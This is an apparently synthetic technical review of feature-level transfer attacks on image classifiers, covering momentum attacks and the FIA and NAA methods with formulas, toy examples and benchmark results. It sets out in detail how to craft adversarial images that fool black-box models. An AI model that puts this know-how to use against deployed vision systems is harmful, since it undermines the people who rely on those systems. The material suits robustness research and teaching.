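# Feature importance and neuron attribution objectives for transferable adversarial examples

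## Background: transfer attacks, hidden features and attribution

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes an image classifier give it the wrong label, although a person notices little or no difference. The classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through a stack of layers to produce one score per class, called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute how the scores respond to every pixel to find the most damaging change. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have a copy of the network.

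In a transfer attack on a black-box model, the attacker builds the adversarial image on a surrogate model, a network they hold and can differentiate, and then submits it to the target model. Attacks based on feature importance, which date from 2021, are transfer attacks that score each feature inside the surrogate by how much it supports the correct label, then alter the image to weaken supporting features and strengthen opposing ones. Attackers hope that different networks rely on much the same features of an object, so that disrupting those features in the surrogate also disrupts them in other networks.

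### Why an image made for one model fools another

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define transfer only for images that fool the surrogate. Such an image transfers if it also fools the target. The attacks discussed here are all untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. Most of the figures below are instead plain success rates, the share of all adversarial images that a model misclassifies, whether or not they fooled the surrogate.

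The usual explanation for transfer, given in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), is that models trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted class changes. If so, closely related models should share more adversarial examples than distant ones, and they seem to. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related architectures. For one such pair, DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, maps of the image regions important to each model's predictions looked similar and overlapped. However, an attacker can't count on having a model closely related to the target.

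Attacks transfer less well to a target that differs more from the surrogate because they overfit to the surrogate. An attack that keeps increasing the surrogate's loss will use anything that raises it, including quirks that no other network has. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026), a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fooled that network on 99.6% of images. The same adversarial images fooled ViT, a transformer-based classifier, only 7.5% of the time.

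### The optimization problem and the momentum attack

Nearly all of these attacks start from one constrained problem:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; J(x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x^{adv}$ the altered one and $y$ the true label. $J$ is the surrogate's loss, normally cross-entropy, which grows as the surrogate assigns less probability to the true label. The infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits each pixel value separately.

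The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The iterative version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It is much stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues measured success rates on the surrogate of 72.3% for FGSM and 100% for I-FGSM. On Inception-v4, a later network of the same family, the rates were 28.2% and 22.8%.

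Their remedy was momentum. The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps, starting from $x^{adv}_0 = x$ and $g_0 = 0$. $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Dividing it by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, puts every step's gradient on the same scale, because raw gradients vary considerably in size between steps. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous accumulated gradient is kept at each step, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

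The usual settings are $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0 to 255 scale, 10 steps, $\alpha = 1.6$ and $\mu = 1$. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, so a pixel reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. With $\mu = 1$, the first gradient counts as much as the last in the accumulated gradient. A direction that appears in the surrogate's gradients for only a few steps tends to cancel out.

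On the same pair of models, MI-FGSM kept the 100% on Inception-v3 and raised the score on Inception-v4 to 48.8%. That is a big gain for one extra line of algebra, but MI-FGSM still overfits to the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM averages 27.7% and MI-FGSM 38.3% over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. Without ResNet-50, the averages drop to about 22% and 33%. MI-FGSM is now used mainly as a component of other attacks. The feature-importance attacks keep its update rule and replace $J$ with a different quantity.

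### From the output to a hidden layer

That different quantity comes from inside the network. Each hidden layer of a convolutional classifier turns its input into a feature map, an array with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each channel is the output of one learned filter applied across the layer's whole input. A neuron is one entry of the array, at one position in one channel, and its value is called its activation. The feature map of layer $k$ for an input $x$ is usually written $f_k(x)$.

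Attackers had several reasons for targeting hidden features. Zhou, Hou and colleagues had a practical one for their early attack in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). In a deep network, the gradient of the loss can be tiny by the time it reaches the pixels, so a few steps achieve little. They added a second term to the loss, the distance between the clean and adversarial feature maps. Its gradient is larger, and a big change in the middle of a network will probably change the output too. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, their attack cut Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 47.3% for MI-FGSM. The feature term doesn't account for all of that difference, since the attack also has a penalty that smooths the perturbation. The attack had no such advantage on VGG-16, a shallower network whose gradients are several orders of magnitude larger, which fits their explanation.

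Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, observed that as the number of I-FGSM steps increased, its images distorted the surrogate's hidden features less and also transferred less. MI-FGSM maintained its distortion. This is a correlation across two attacks, and momentum changes more than feature distortion, but it suggested maximizing the distortion directly.

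A third line of evidence comes from *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019), which used feature inversion, a method that searches for an image whose features match a given set. Inverting the deep features of an image attacked at the network's output produced an image that looked very much like the clean one. The attack had changed the predicted label but left the network's internal representation of the scene largely intact.

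Attacks on middle layers usually transfer best. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) found this in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* when they attacked Inception-v3 and VGG-16 at different depths. They argue that early layers have not yet formed features that separate the classes, and that late layers have adapted to the particular model.

### Two early objectives and what they miss

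Two attacks from this period matter mostly because the later methods were developed in direct response to them. Neither is among the seventeen untargeted attacks with modified objectives that the 2026 benchmark compares.

Naseer and colleagues' attack, the neural representation distortion method (NRDM), drops the output loss altogether and maximizes one distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NRDM} = \| f_k(x^{adv}) - f_k(x) \|_2$$

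The attack needs no label, so it also works against object detectors and segmentation networks built on the same kind of features. It starts by adding a little random noise, because at the clean image the distance is zero and there is no useful gradient to follow.

However, distance doesn't capture the direction in which activations change. Suppose a hidden layer has three neurons, with activations 4, 1 and 4 on the clean image, and the true-class logit is $2a_1 + a_2 - 2a_3$, which equals 1 on that image. Neurons 1 and 2 raise the logit, and neuron 3 lowers it. If the other classes' logits stay fixed, the attacker wants this logit to be as low as possible.

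| Change to the layer | New activations | Distance | True-class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 rises by 3 | 7, 1, 4 | 3.00 | 7 |
| All three fall by 1 | 3, 0, 3 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 fall by 1, neuron 3 rises by 1 | 3, 0, 5 | 1.73 | −4 |

NRDM's objective gives its highest score to the change that leaves the model most confident in the right answer. It also gives the last two rows the same score, though one lowers the logit by 1 and the other by 5. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) criticize this kind of scoring in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, arguing that maximizing distortion destroys opposing features along with supporting ones, when an attacker should strengthen the opposing ones. A real attack can't set activations freely, though, and distorting a feature map usually does harm the model's prediction,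 or NRDM wouldn't have worked.

Ganeshan and colleagues' feature disruptive attack (FDA) does try to tell the two kinds apart. At each position $(h, w)$ it takes the mean activation across channels, $C_k(h,w)$, and treats neurons above the mean on the clean image as supporters of the current prediction. For one layer it maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{FDA} = \log D\big(f_k(x^{adv}) \,|\, f_k(x) < C_k\big) - \log D\big(f_k(x^{adv}) \,|\, f_k(x) > C_k\big)$$

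where $D$ is the L2 norm of the selected activations. Raising this pushes up the neurons that started low and pushes down those that started high. The original attack adds the objective up over every layer with a non-linearity.

Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation need not support the prediction, and call the rule a usable approximation. It works poorly in the three-neuron layer, read as three channels at one position. The mean is 3, so FDA lowers neurons 1 and 3 and raises neuron 2. Moving each by one unit gives activations of 3, 2 and 3 and raises the logit to 2. The rule moves two of the three neurons the wrong way because a neuron's activation strength does not determine how later layers use its signal. FDA also does not weight neurons individually beyond splitting them into those to raise and those to lower.

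In measured transfer, neither objective beats the plain momentum attack everywhere. Wang, Guo and colleagues ran all three under the usual settings, with these success rates on Inception-v4:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 41.6% | 60.3% | 42.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 52.5% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 48.2% | 59.1% | 52.3% |
| VGG-16 | 81.1% | 72.8% | 76.7% |

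Moving the attack to a hidden layer helped on three surrogates and hurt on the fourth. FDA's sorting rule did not consistently beat raw distance. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FDA because it restricts the attack to a single middle layer, and Ganeshan and colleagues designed FDA mainly to do thorough damage inside the attacked network.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020), the immediate precursor of the importance-weighted attacks, uses gradients to decide which features matter. It targets features that diverse architectures are likely to use. The attack averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a channel, which gives one weight per channel. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets negative values to zero. This produces an attention map, which shows which parts of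 the image support the class. The attack then increases both the ordinary loss and the squared distance between the clean and adversarial attention maps. The class score now shapes the weights, but all positions in a channel share one weight, and the added term is still a distance. Setting negative values to zero also removes the regions with evidence against the label, which an attacker would want to strengthen.

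### Attribution

These attacks did not compute a signed score for each neuron's contribution to the output. Attribution methods compute such scores for neurons or pixels. Researchers first developed these methods to explain a model's decisions.

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient. For a hidden layer it is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{\partial\, l(x, y)}{\partial f_k(x)}$$

where $l(x, y)$ is the true-class logit. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit would change if that one neuron's activation rose slightly. In the three-neuron layer the gradient is 2, 1, −2, which has every sign right. Multiplying it by the activations gives 8, 1 and −8, a measure of what each neuron contributes at its present strength. Those three numbers sum to 1, the logit itself.

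They sum exactly only because the toy logit is linear. A gradient describes the function at one point, and real networks contain units that flatten out. Suppose an output rises with an activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays constant, so $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times activation, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 without that neuron. This effect, called saturation, can give an important feature a score of zero because small changes in the feature no longer affect the output.

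Integrated gradients get round this by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline image $b$, usually black, to the real image $x$. For pixel $i$ the attribution is

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + s(x - b)\big)\, ds$$

with $F$ the model's output for the class and $s$ running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice one samples a number of images along the line and averages their gradients. Applied to the saturating unit, with the path going from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. It averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full amount by which the output rose.

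The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the model gives the black baseline image a score near zero, they add up to roughly the model's output. The choice of baseline still affects the individual attributions, because a pixel that is already black in the real image gets zero even if it matters to the model's output.

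Gradients have a second problem besides saturation when used to attack hidden layers. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that maps of the raw gradient at a middle layer look noisy, with large values away from the object, and blamed information specific to the surrogate. Their aggregate gradient reduces the noise by averaging gradients over many randomly masked copies of the image, while Zhang and colleagues addressed saturation by extending path attribution to hidden neurons. Completeness alone does not protect against the noise. It guarantees that the attributions sum to the change in the surrogate's score, so a feature that raises that score gets full credit even if no other model has it.

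## Weighting features by gradients averaged over masked images

Wang and colleagues developed the aggregate gradient for their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA). The attacker uses the aggregate gradient to give each neuron in one hidden layer a signed weight, then changes the image to lower the weighted sum of that layer's activations.

### Computing the weights

The attacker starts with a clean image $x$, its true label $y$, a surrogate and a layer $k$, then sets the drop probability $p_d$ and the number of masks $N$. Each mask $M^n$ is an array the same size as the image, in which every entry is 0 with probability $p_d$ and 1 otherwise. Multiplying the image by the mask blacks out a random share of it. At $p_d = 0.3$, a 224 by 224 image, the usual input size for VGG-16, loses about 15,000 of its 50,176 pixels.

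The attacker runs each masked copy through the surrogate and takes the gradient of the true-class logit at layer $k$. Adding up the $N$ gradients and normalizing the sum gives the weights:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, l(x \odot M^n, y)}{\partial f_k(x \odot M^n)}, \qquad M^n \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1 - p_d)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $C$ is the L2 norm of the sum, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is a rescaled sum that differs from an average only by a constant factor. This factor doesn't affect the attack because MI-FGSM divides every gradient by its norm before using it, so only the signs and relative sizes of the weights matter.

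A small example shows what the summing does. Suppose a layer has three features, and the attacker computes gradients over four masks:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Mask 2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Mask 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Mask 4 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Weight | 0.894 | 0 | −0.447 |

The norm of the sum is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 0^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 3.578$, and dividing by it gives the bottom row. Feature B has the largest gradient under every mask, but its sign keeps changing, so the values cancel. An attacker who used only the gradient (0.8, 1.2, −0.4) would get weights of 0.535, 0.802 and −0.267, and would rank B first. C's gradients are at most half the size of B's, but C gets more weight because its sign never changes. In a real network the cancellation is rarely exact, so a feature like B usually keeps some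 weight.

### Attacking with fixed weights

With the weights in hand, the attacker minimizes one sum over all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FIA}(x^{adv}) = \sum \bar\Delta_k \odot f_k(x^{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

In the example, the weighted sum is 0.894 times A's activation minus 0.447 times C's. Weakening A by one unit lowers the sum as much as strengthening C by two, and changing B has no effect. With the single-gradient weights, changing B would have lowered the sum the most.

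This weighting fixes the fault in NRDM, the attack that maximizes raw feature distance. In the earlier three-neuron example, the gradient was (2, 1, −2), so the weighted sum is the true-class logit divided by 3. The change with the highest NRDM score, which raised the logit to 7, now scores worst, and the change that lowered it to −4 scores best.

The attacker minimizes the sum by running MI-FGSM with $\mathcal{L}_{FIA}$ in place of $J$ and subtracting the signed step instead of adding it. The attacker computes the weights once, from masked copies of the clean image, and keeps them fixed through all ten steps. With Wang and colleagues' settings, this takes 30 gradient computations for the weights and 10 for the attack.

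The chain rule shows how close this is to an ordinary attack on the logit. The gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels is a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_x\, l(x^{adv}, y) = \left(\frac{\partial f_k(x^{adv})}{\partial x^{adv}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial\, l(x^{adv}, y)}{\partial f_k(x^{adv})}$$

The right-hand factor carries the gradient from the output back to layer $k$, and the left-hand factor carries it from there to the pixels. FIA replaces the right-hand factor with $\bar\Delta_k$ but still recomputes the left-hand factor at each step. If the attacker used the current, unaveraged gradient at layer $k$ as the weights and refreshed it at every step, the attack would be descent on the true-class logit. FIA differs from that attack in that it averages the right-hand factor and keeps it fixed across steps.

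Because the feature weights are frozen, the layers above $k$ play no part in the ten steps, and the objective doesn't measure whether the surrogate's prediction has changed. This may be why FIA fools Inception-ResNet-v2 on only 89.2% of images when that network is the surrogate, compared with 99.3% for MI-FGSM. On the other three surrogates, FIA's rate is at least 98.3%.

For VGG-16, the paper names only the layer, Conv3_3, but the example command in Wang and colleagues' public code takes the feature map after that layer's ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Activations there can't go below zero, so the attack can lower a supporting neuron's activation by at most its clean value. ReLU also passes no gradient back through a neuron whose input is negative, so the attack can't deliberately switch on an opposing neuron in that state. It can strengthen only opposing neurons that are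 already active or that become active as a side effect of other changes.

The same command sets a parameter named "probb" to 0.7. This is evidently the share of pixels kept, since the paper's drop probability is 0.3. Using 0.7 as the drop probability would black out most of the image.

### Why mask the image?

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that people can't see. It therefore learns features of the object itself along with "noisy" features that other networks may not share, and masking is meant to separate the two.

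Dropping random pixels changes fine detail but preserves the object's shape and general texture. The gradients of object features should therefore stay similar across masks, while those of model-specific features should fluctuate and largely cancel when summed. In the worked example, A and C behave like object features and B like a model-specific one.

This argument doesn't show that other networks use the same features, because all the gradients come from one network and measure only stability under masking. A feature could be perfectly stable in the surrogate and still be absent from every other model. The method only needs stable features to be shared between networks often enough, and the transfer results are the main evidence that they are.

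In a *Supplementary* document published with the paper, Wang and colleagues replaced masking with four other transformations and measured success from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4:

| Transformation used for the weights | Success on Inception-v4 |
|---|---|
| Random masking | 83.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.8% |
| Median filter | 62.5% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 60.2% |
| JPEG compression | 59.8% |

The stated reason for masking doesn't explain these differences. All five transformations disturb fine detail and, at moderate strength, leave the object recognizable, but masking leads by almost 18 points. Randomness is one possible explanation. Masking and added noise give a different image each time, whereas a filter or a JPEG encoder at a fixed setting always gives the same image, so averaging has no effect. Noise does come second, but its result is much closer to those of the filters than to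 that of masking. The document doesn't report how strong each transformation was or whether it was tuned, so the gap may partly reflect masking being better tuned.

### Results in the original tests

Wang and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set made for a 2017 adversarial attack competition. Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 each served as the surrogate. The targets were seven normally trained networks (the four surrogates plus Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) and five adversarially trained models from the Inception family. The attacks used the usual perturbation budget and step settings.

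When images crafted on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, FIA succeeded on 83.5% of them, compared with 60.3% for NRDM and 41.6% for MI-FGSM. The next table averages each attack's success rate over the six normally trained networks other than the surrogate. PIDIM, the strongest of the other attacks in most of these tests, combines noise applied in patches with random resizing and padding of the image at every step. An attacker can use FIA and PIDIM together, since FIA changes the objective and PIDIM changes how the attack takes its steps.

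| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | NRDM | PIDIM | FIA | FIA with PIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37% | 44% | 61% | 74% | 82% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 47% | 57% | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| ResNet-152 | 65% | 70% | 86% | 87% | 92% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 74% | 91% | 96% | 97% |

FIA beats NRDM and FDA, the two earlier feature attacks in the comparison, on every pair of models. It leads PIDIM by about 13 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but by less than 2 with ResNet-152. When attacks transfer from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v4, PIDIM reaches 78.0% and FIA 77.5%. Over all 24 pairs of different models, FIA leads PIDIM by about 7 points on average. The paper reports an average improvement of 9.5 points but doesn't specify which attack or attacks that figure refers to.

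The choice of surrogate matters at least as much as the choice of attack. Starting from MI-FGSM on Inception-v3, switching the attack to FIA adds 37 points, while switching the surrogate to VGG-16 adds 47, though the six targets then differ slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that simpler models give more transferable examples because a larger model has a larger search space, with more local optima where the attack can get stuck. VGG-16 is shallower and simpler in layout than the other three surrogates, but it has the most parameters, so it is smaller only in some respects.

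Results on the five adversarially trained models are more mixed. The main rival here is PITIDIM, which is PIDIM plus a technique that optimizes the perturbation over shifted copies of the image. These are averages over the five targets:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PITIDIM | FIA | FIA with PITIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 16% | 39% | 44% | 60% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 22% | 54% | 48% | 54% |
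| ResNet-152 | 33% | 54% | 60% | 67% |
| VGG-16 | 60% | 51% | 83% | 74% |

FIA alone far outperforms MI-FGSM throughout. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, however, FIA does worse than PITIDIM, and adding it to PITIDIM gains almost nothing. With VGG-16, the combination does worse than FIA alone, apparently because PITIDIM works poorly with that surrogate, scoring below plain MI-FGSM.

Wang and colleagues also attacked these five models with an ensemble of four surrogates, two ResNets and two VGGs. FIA averaged 87%, compared with 78% for the best rival. FIA's average was only about 3 points higher than with VGG-16 alone.

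FIA does worst against defences that process the image before classifying it. The supplementary document covers the top three defences from the 2017 competition, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. One of them, HGD, runs the image through a trained denoiser. FIA alone got past it on 15.4% of images, compared with 5% for MI-FGSM and 20% for an attack that only optimizes over shifted copies of the image. Combining FIA with four earlier techniques for improving transfer raised success to 68.1%, compared with 51.0% for the four without FIA. FIA's weights evidently add something those techniques lack, but on their own they rarely produce a perturbation that survives denoising.

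### Matching the amount of computation

In these tests, FIA computes 40 gradients, while the other methods compute 10. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues reran the other methods for 40 steps with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and reported the results in the supplementary document. In the table below, DIM is the random resizing and padding method alone, and PIM is the patch-wise method alone.

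| Attack | Inception-v4, 10 steps | Inception-v4, 40 steps | Six-target average, 10 steps | Six-target average, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6% | 37.3% | 37% | 35% |
| PIM | 55.8% | 51.8% | 55% | 52% |
| FDA | 42.4% | 57.3% | 33% | 39% |
| NRDM | 60.3% | 74.8% | 44% | 50% |
| DIM | 64.6% | 77.3% | 49% | 61% |
| PIDIM | 70.5% | 78.6% | 61% | 62% |

FIA stays ahead of all of them, at 83.5% on Inception-v4 and 74% on average. With more steps, MI-FGSM and PIM get worse, but the other four rivals improve, NRDM and DIM by a lot. The document's explanation that rivals tend to get worse because they overfit therefore fits only two of the six. On Inception-v4, FIA's lead over NRDM shrinks from 23 points to 9, so much of the 23-point gap came from stopping NRDM early. The lead holds up much better on less similar networks such as VGG-16, where NRDM reaches only 42.9% after 40 steps,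 against FIA's 71.4%.

Counting gradients slightly overstates how much computation FIA needs. The 30 gradient computations for the weights backpropagate only from the output to layer $k$, and the 10 attack steps run only the layers up to $k$. The 30 computations are also independent, so an attacker with enough memory can run them in a single batch, whereas the steps of an iterative attack must run in order.

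### Choosing the drop probability, the number of masks and the layer

Wang and colleagues varied the drop probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of masks from 5 to 40, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They measured success on two normally trained targets, Inception-ResNet-v2 and VGG-16, and two adversarially trained ones.

The drop probability strongly affected attack success. At 0.5, success fell considerably on all four targets, which the paper attributes to the loss of important structure in the image. The best values were 0.2 to 0.3 for normally trained targets and around 0.1 for adversarially trained ones. The paper uses 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

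Using more masks improved the attack, with diminishing returns, and the final version uses 30. The steady improvement fits the idea that each extra mask cancels a little more of the fluctuation in the gradients. If masking worked only because blacked-out images give better gradients, a handful of masks should do almost as well as 30.

The layer for each surrogate was chosen from a shortlist of middle layers based on its results. The chosen layers were Mixed_5b in Inception-v3, Conv_4a in Inception-ResNet-v2, Conv3_3 in VGG-16 and the last layer of the second block in ResNet-152. NRDM and FDA were run on the same layers, which may not have been the best ones for them.

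Two of these choices give FIA some advantage over a real attacker. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target model is adversarially trained can't tell whether to drop 10% or 30% of the pixels. The four targets used for tuning also appear in the main results, and the paper describes no separate images or models held back for the purpose. The scores are therefore probably a little higher than an attacker would get on an unfamiliar target. The effect is unlikely to be large, since Wang and colleagues found that the settings affected different targets in roughly the same way.

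### Separating the averaging from the objective

FIA differs from NRDM in both its objective and its weights, so the main results can't show which of the two changes improved transfer. To find out, Wang and colleagues compared three losses, each of which the attacker maximizes at the same layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum \big| f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv}) \big|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \sum \Delta_{clean} \odot \big( f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv}) \big)$$

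$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \sum \bar\Delta_k \odot \big( f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv}) \big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is an unweighted distance, much like NRDM's. $\mathcal{L}_2$ weights each neuron by a single gradient taken on the clean image. $\mathcal{L}_3$ uses the weights averaged over masks and is equivalent to FIA, because $f_k(x)$ doesn't change during the attack, so maximizing the weighted drop is the same as minimizing the weighted sum.

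$\mathcal{L}_3$ beat both other losses in every case, by a reportedly large margin. The comparison with $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the more informative one because the two losses differ only in the source of their weights. Both are linear in the features, with signed weights for individual neurons that stay fixed for the whole attack. A fixed linear objective is therefore not enough for FIA's level of transfer, and averaging over masked copies makes a large contribution of its own.

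Tests with other transformations support the same conclusion. Weights computed from smoothed or JPEG-compressed images, used in the same linear objective, reached about 60% on Inception-v4, no better than NRDM's unweighted distance. At least on that pair of models, giving neurons signed weights helped little unless the weights were good.

All three losses keep their weights fixed as the image changes, so comparing them can't show whether fixing the weights helps transfer, hurts it or only saves computation. At the clean image, the pixel gradient of $\mathcal{L}_2$ equals that of the true-class logit up to sign, and the attack using $\mathcal{L}_2$ differs from plain descent on that logit only after the first step. Running both attacks would have measured the effect of fixing the weights directly. MI-FGSM is the closest published comparison, but it uses cross-entropy, which also depends on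 the scores of the other classes.

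## Weighting neurons by attribution along a path from a blank image

The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), which Zhang and colleagues published a year after FIA, takes its weights from darkened copies of the image rather than the masked copies FIA uses. The darkened copies run in equal steps from almost black to the original. In its default form, the rest of the attack is the same as FIA, although Zhang and colleagues derived it from attribution theory.

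### The complaint about saturated gradients

FIA takes its gradients on masked copies of the image, never on the original, so Zhang and colleagues' objection that it relies on gradients at the original image, where they can be saturated, is not quite accurate. The objection better fits $\mathcal{L}_2$, which takes its weights from a single clean-image gradient and did worse than FIA in FIA's own ablation.

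Masking doesn't necessarily escape saturation, though. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a = 2x$, where $x$ is the average brightness of a large patch of the image, and the output is $F = \min(a, 1)$. The original image has $x = 1$, so the activation is 2 and the output is flat. Blacking out 30% of the pixels at random lowers $x$ to about 0.7 and the activation to about 1.4, where the output is still flat. Practically every mask gives a gradient of zero, and so does the average. Darkening the whole image to less than half its brightness takes the activation below 1, where the gradient is 1. NAA's copies include images this dark because it darkens the whole image by many different amounts, whereas FIA's random masks change the image in many directions but by roughly the same amount.

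It is less obvious that an attacker should weaken a saturated neuron. A perturbation within the usual budget might lower this activation from 2 to 1.8, which does not change the surrogate's output. Weakening the neuron helps only if the target uses a similar feature and is not saturated at that level. NAA's weights therefore have to be justified by how well the attack transfers.

### Attributing the output to a hidden neuron

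Integrated gradients divide the model's output among the pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons. Write $x_s = b + s(x - b)$ for the point a fraction $s$ of the way from the baseline image $b$ to the real image $x$, and $a_j(x_s)$ for the activation of neuron $j$ at that point. A pixel affects the output only through the neurons of the hidden layer, so the chain rule splits its gradient into one term per neuron:

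$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

To get the attribution of one neuron, put this into the formula for integrated gradients, keep only the term for that neuron, and add up over all pixels:

$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x_s)\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}(x_s)\, ds$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues call $A_j$ the neuron's conductance because it measures how much of the pixels' attribution flows through that neuron. Completeness still holds, so the conductances of all the neurons in any single layer add up to $F(x) - F(b)$.

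The formula appears to require a lot of computation because it contains the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel at every point on the path. Zhang and colleagues estimated nearly a million gradient operations per point. Dhamdhere and colleagues had also found that their implementation scaled badly, so they limited one experiment to 100 images.

### The zero-covariance shortcut

Zhang and colleagues cut the cost with an assumption. At each point on the path, the attribution multiplies two quantities:

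$$u = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}, \qquad v = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The upper gradient $u$ depends on the layers above the neuron and gives the output's response to it. The lower gradient $v$ depends on the layers below, and gives the rate at which the activation changes as the image brightens. The attribution is the average of $uv$ over the path, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

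$$\overline{uv} = \bar u\,\bar v + \mathrm{cov}(u, v)$$

If the covariance is zero, the two averages can be computed separately. The average of $v$ needs no gradients at all, since by the fundamental theorem of calculus it equals the total change in activation, $\Delta a_j = a_j(x) - a_j(b)$. That leaves the average of $u$, which Zhang and colleagues call integrated attention:

$$A_j \approx \Delta a_j \cdot IA_j, \qquad IA_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\Big(b + \tfrac{m}{n}(x - b)\Big)$$

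One backward pass per point gives $u$ for every neuron in the layer, so thirty points need thirty passes.

The shortcut works perfectly for some neurons and badly for others. The examples below again use $F = \min(a, 1)$, with the input $x$ running from 0 to 1. The first neuron, with $a = 2x$, is an example Dhamdhere and colleagues use to explain saturation. The second, with $a = 2x^2$, reaches the same final activation but grows slowly at first and faster later.

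| | $a = 2x$ | $a = 2x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the real image | 0 | 0 |
| Point where the output goes flat | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 0.707$ |
| Integrated attention | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Change in activation | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut attribution | 1 | 1.41 |
| True change in output | 1 | 1 |

For the first neuron, the activation grows at a constant rate of 2, so $v$ can't vary with $u$ and the covariance is zero. The shortcut recovers the full contribution that the gradient at the image misses. For the second neuron, $u$ is 1 while the activation grows slowly and 0 once it grows fast. The covariance is −0.41, and ignoring it overstates the contribution by 41%. The attribution then no longer matches the change in output, so completeness fails.

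Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that $u$ and $v$ come from different parts of the network. In the second example they also come from different parts, the functions $\min(a,1)$ and $2x^2$, but they are still correlated. Both are evaluated on the same sequence of images, so anything that changes along the sequence can move them together. The size of the covariance in a real classifier has to be measured, and the paper reports no measurement of it.

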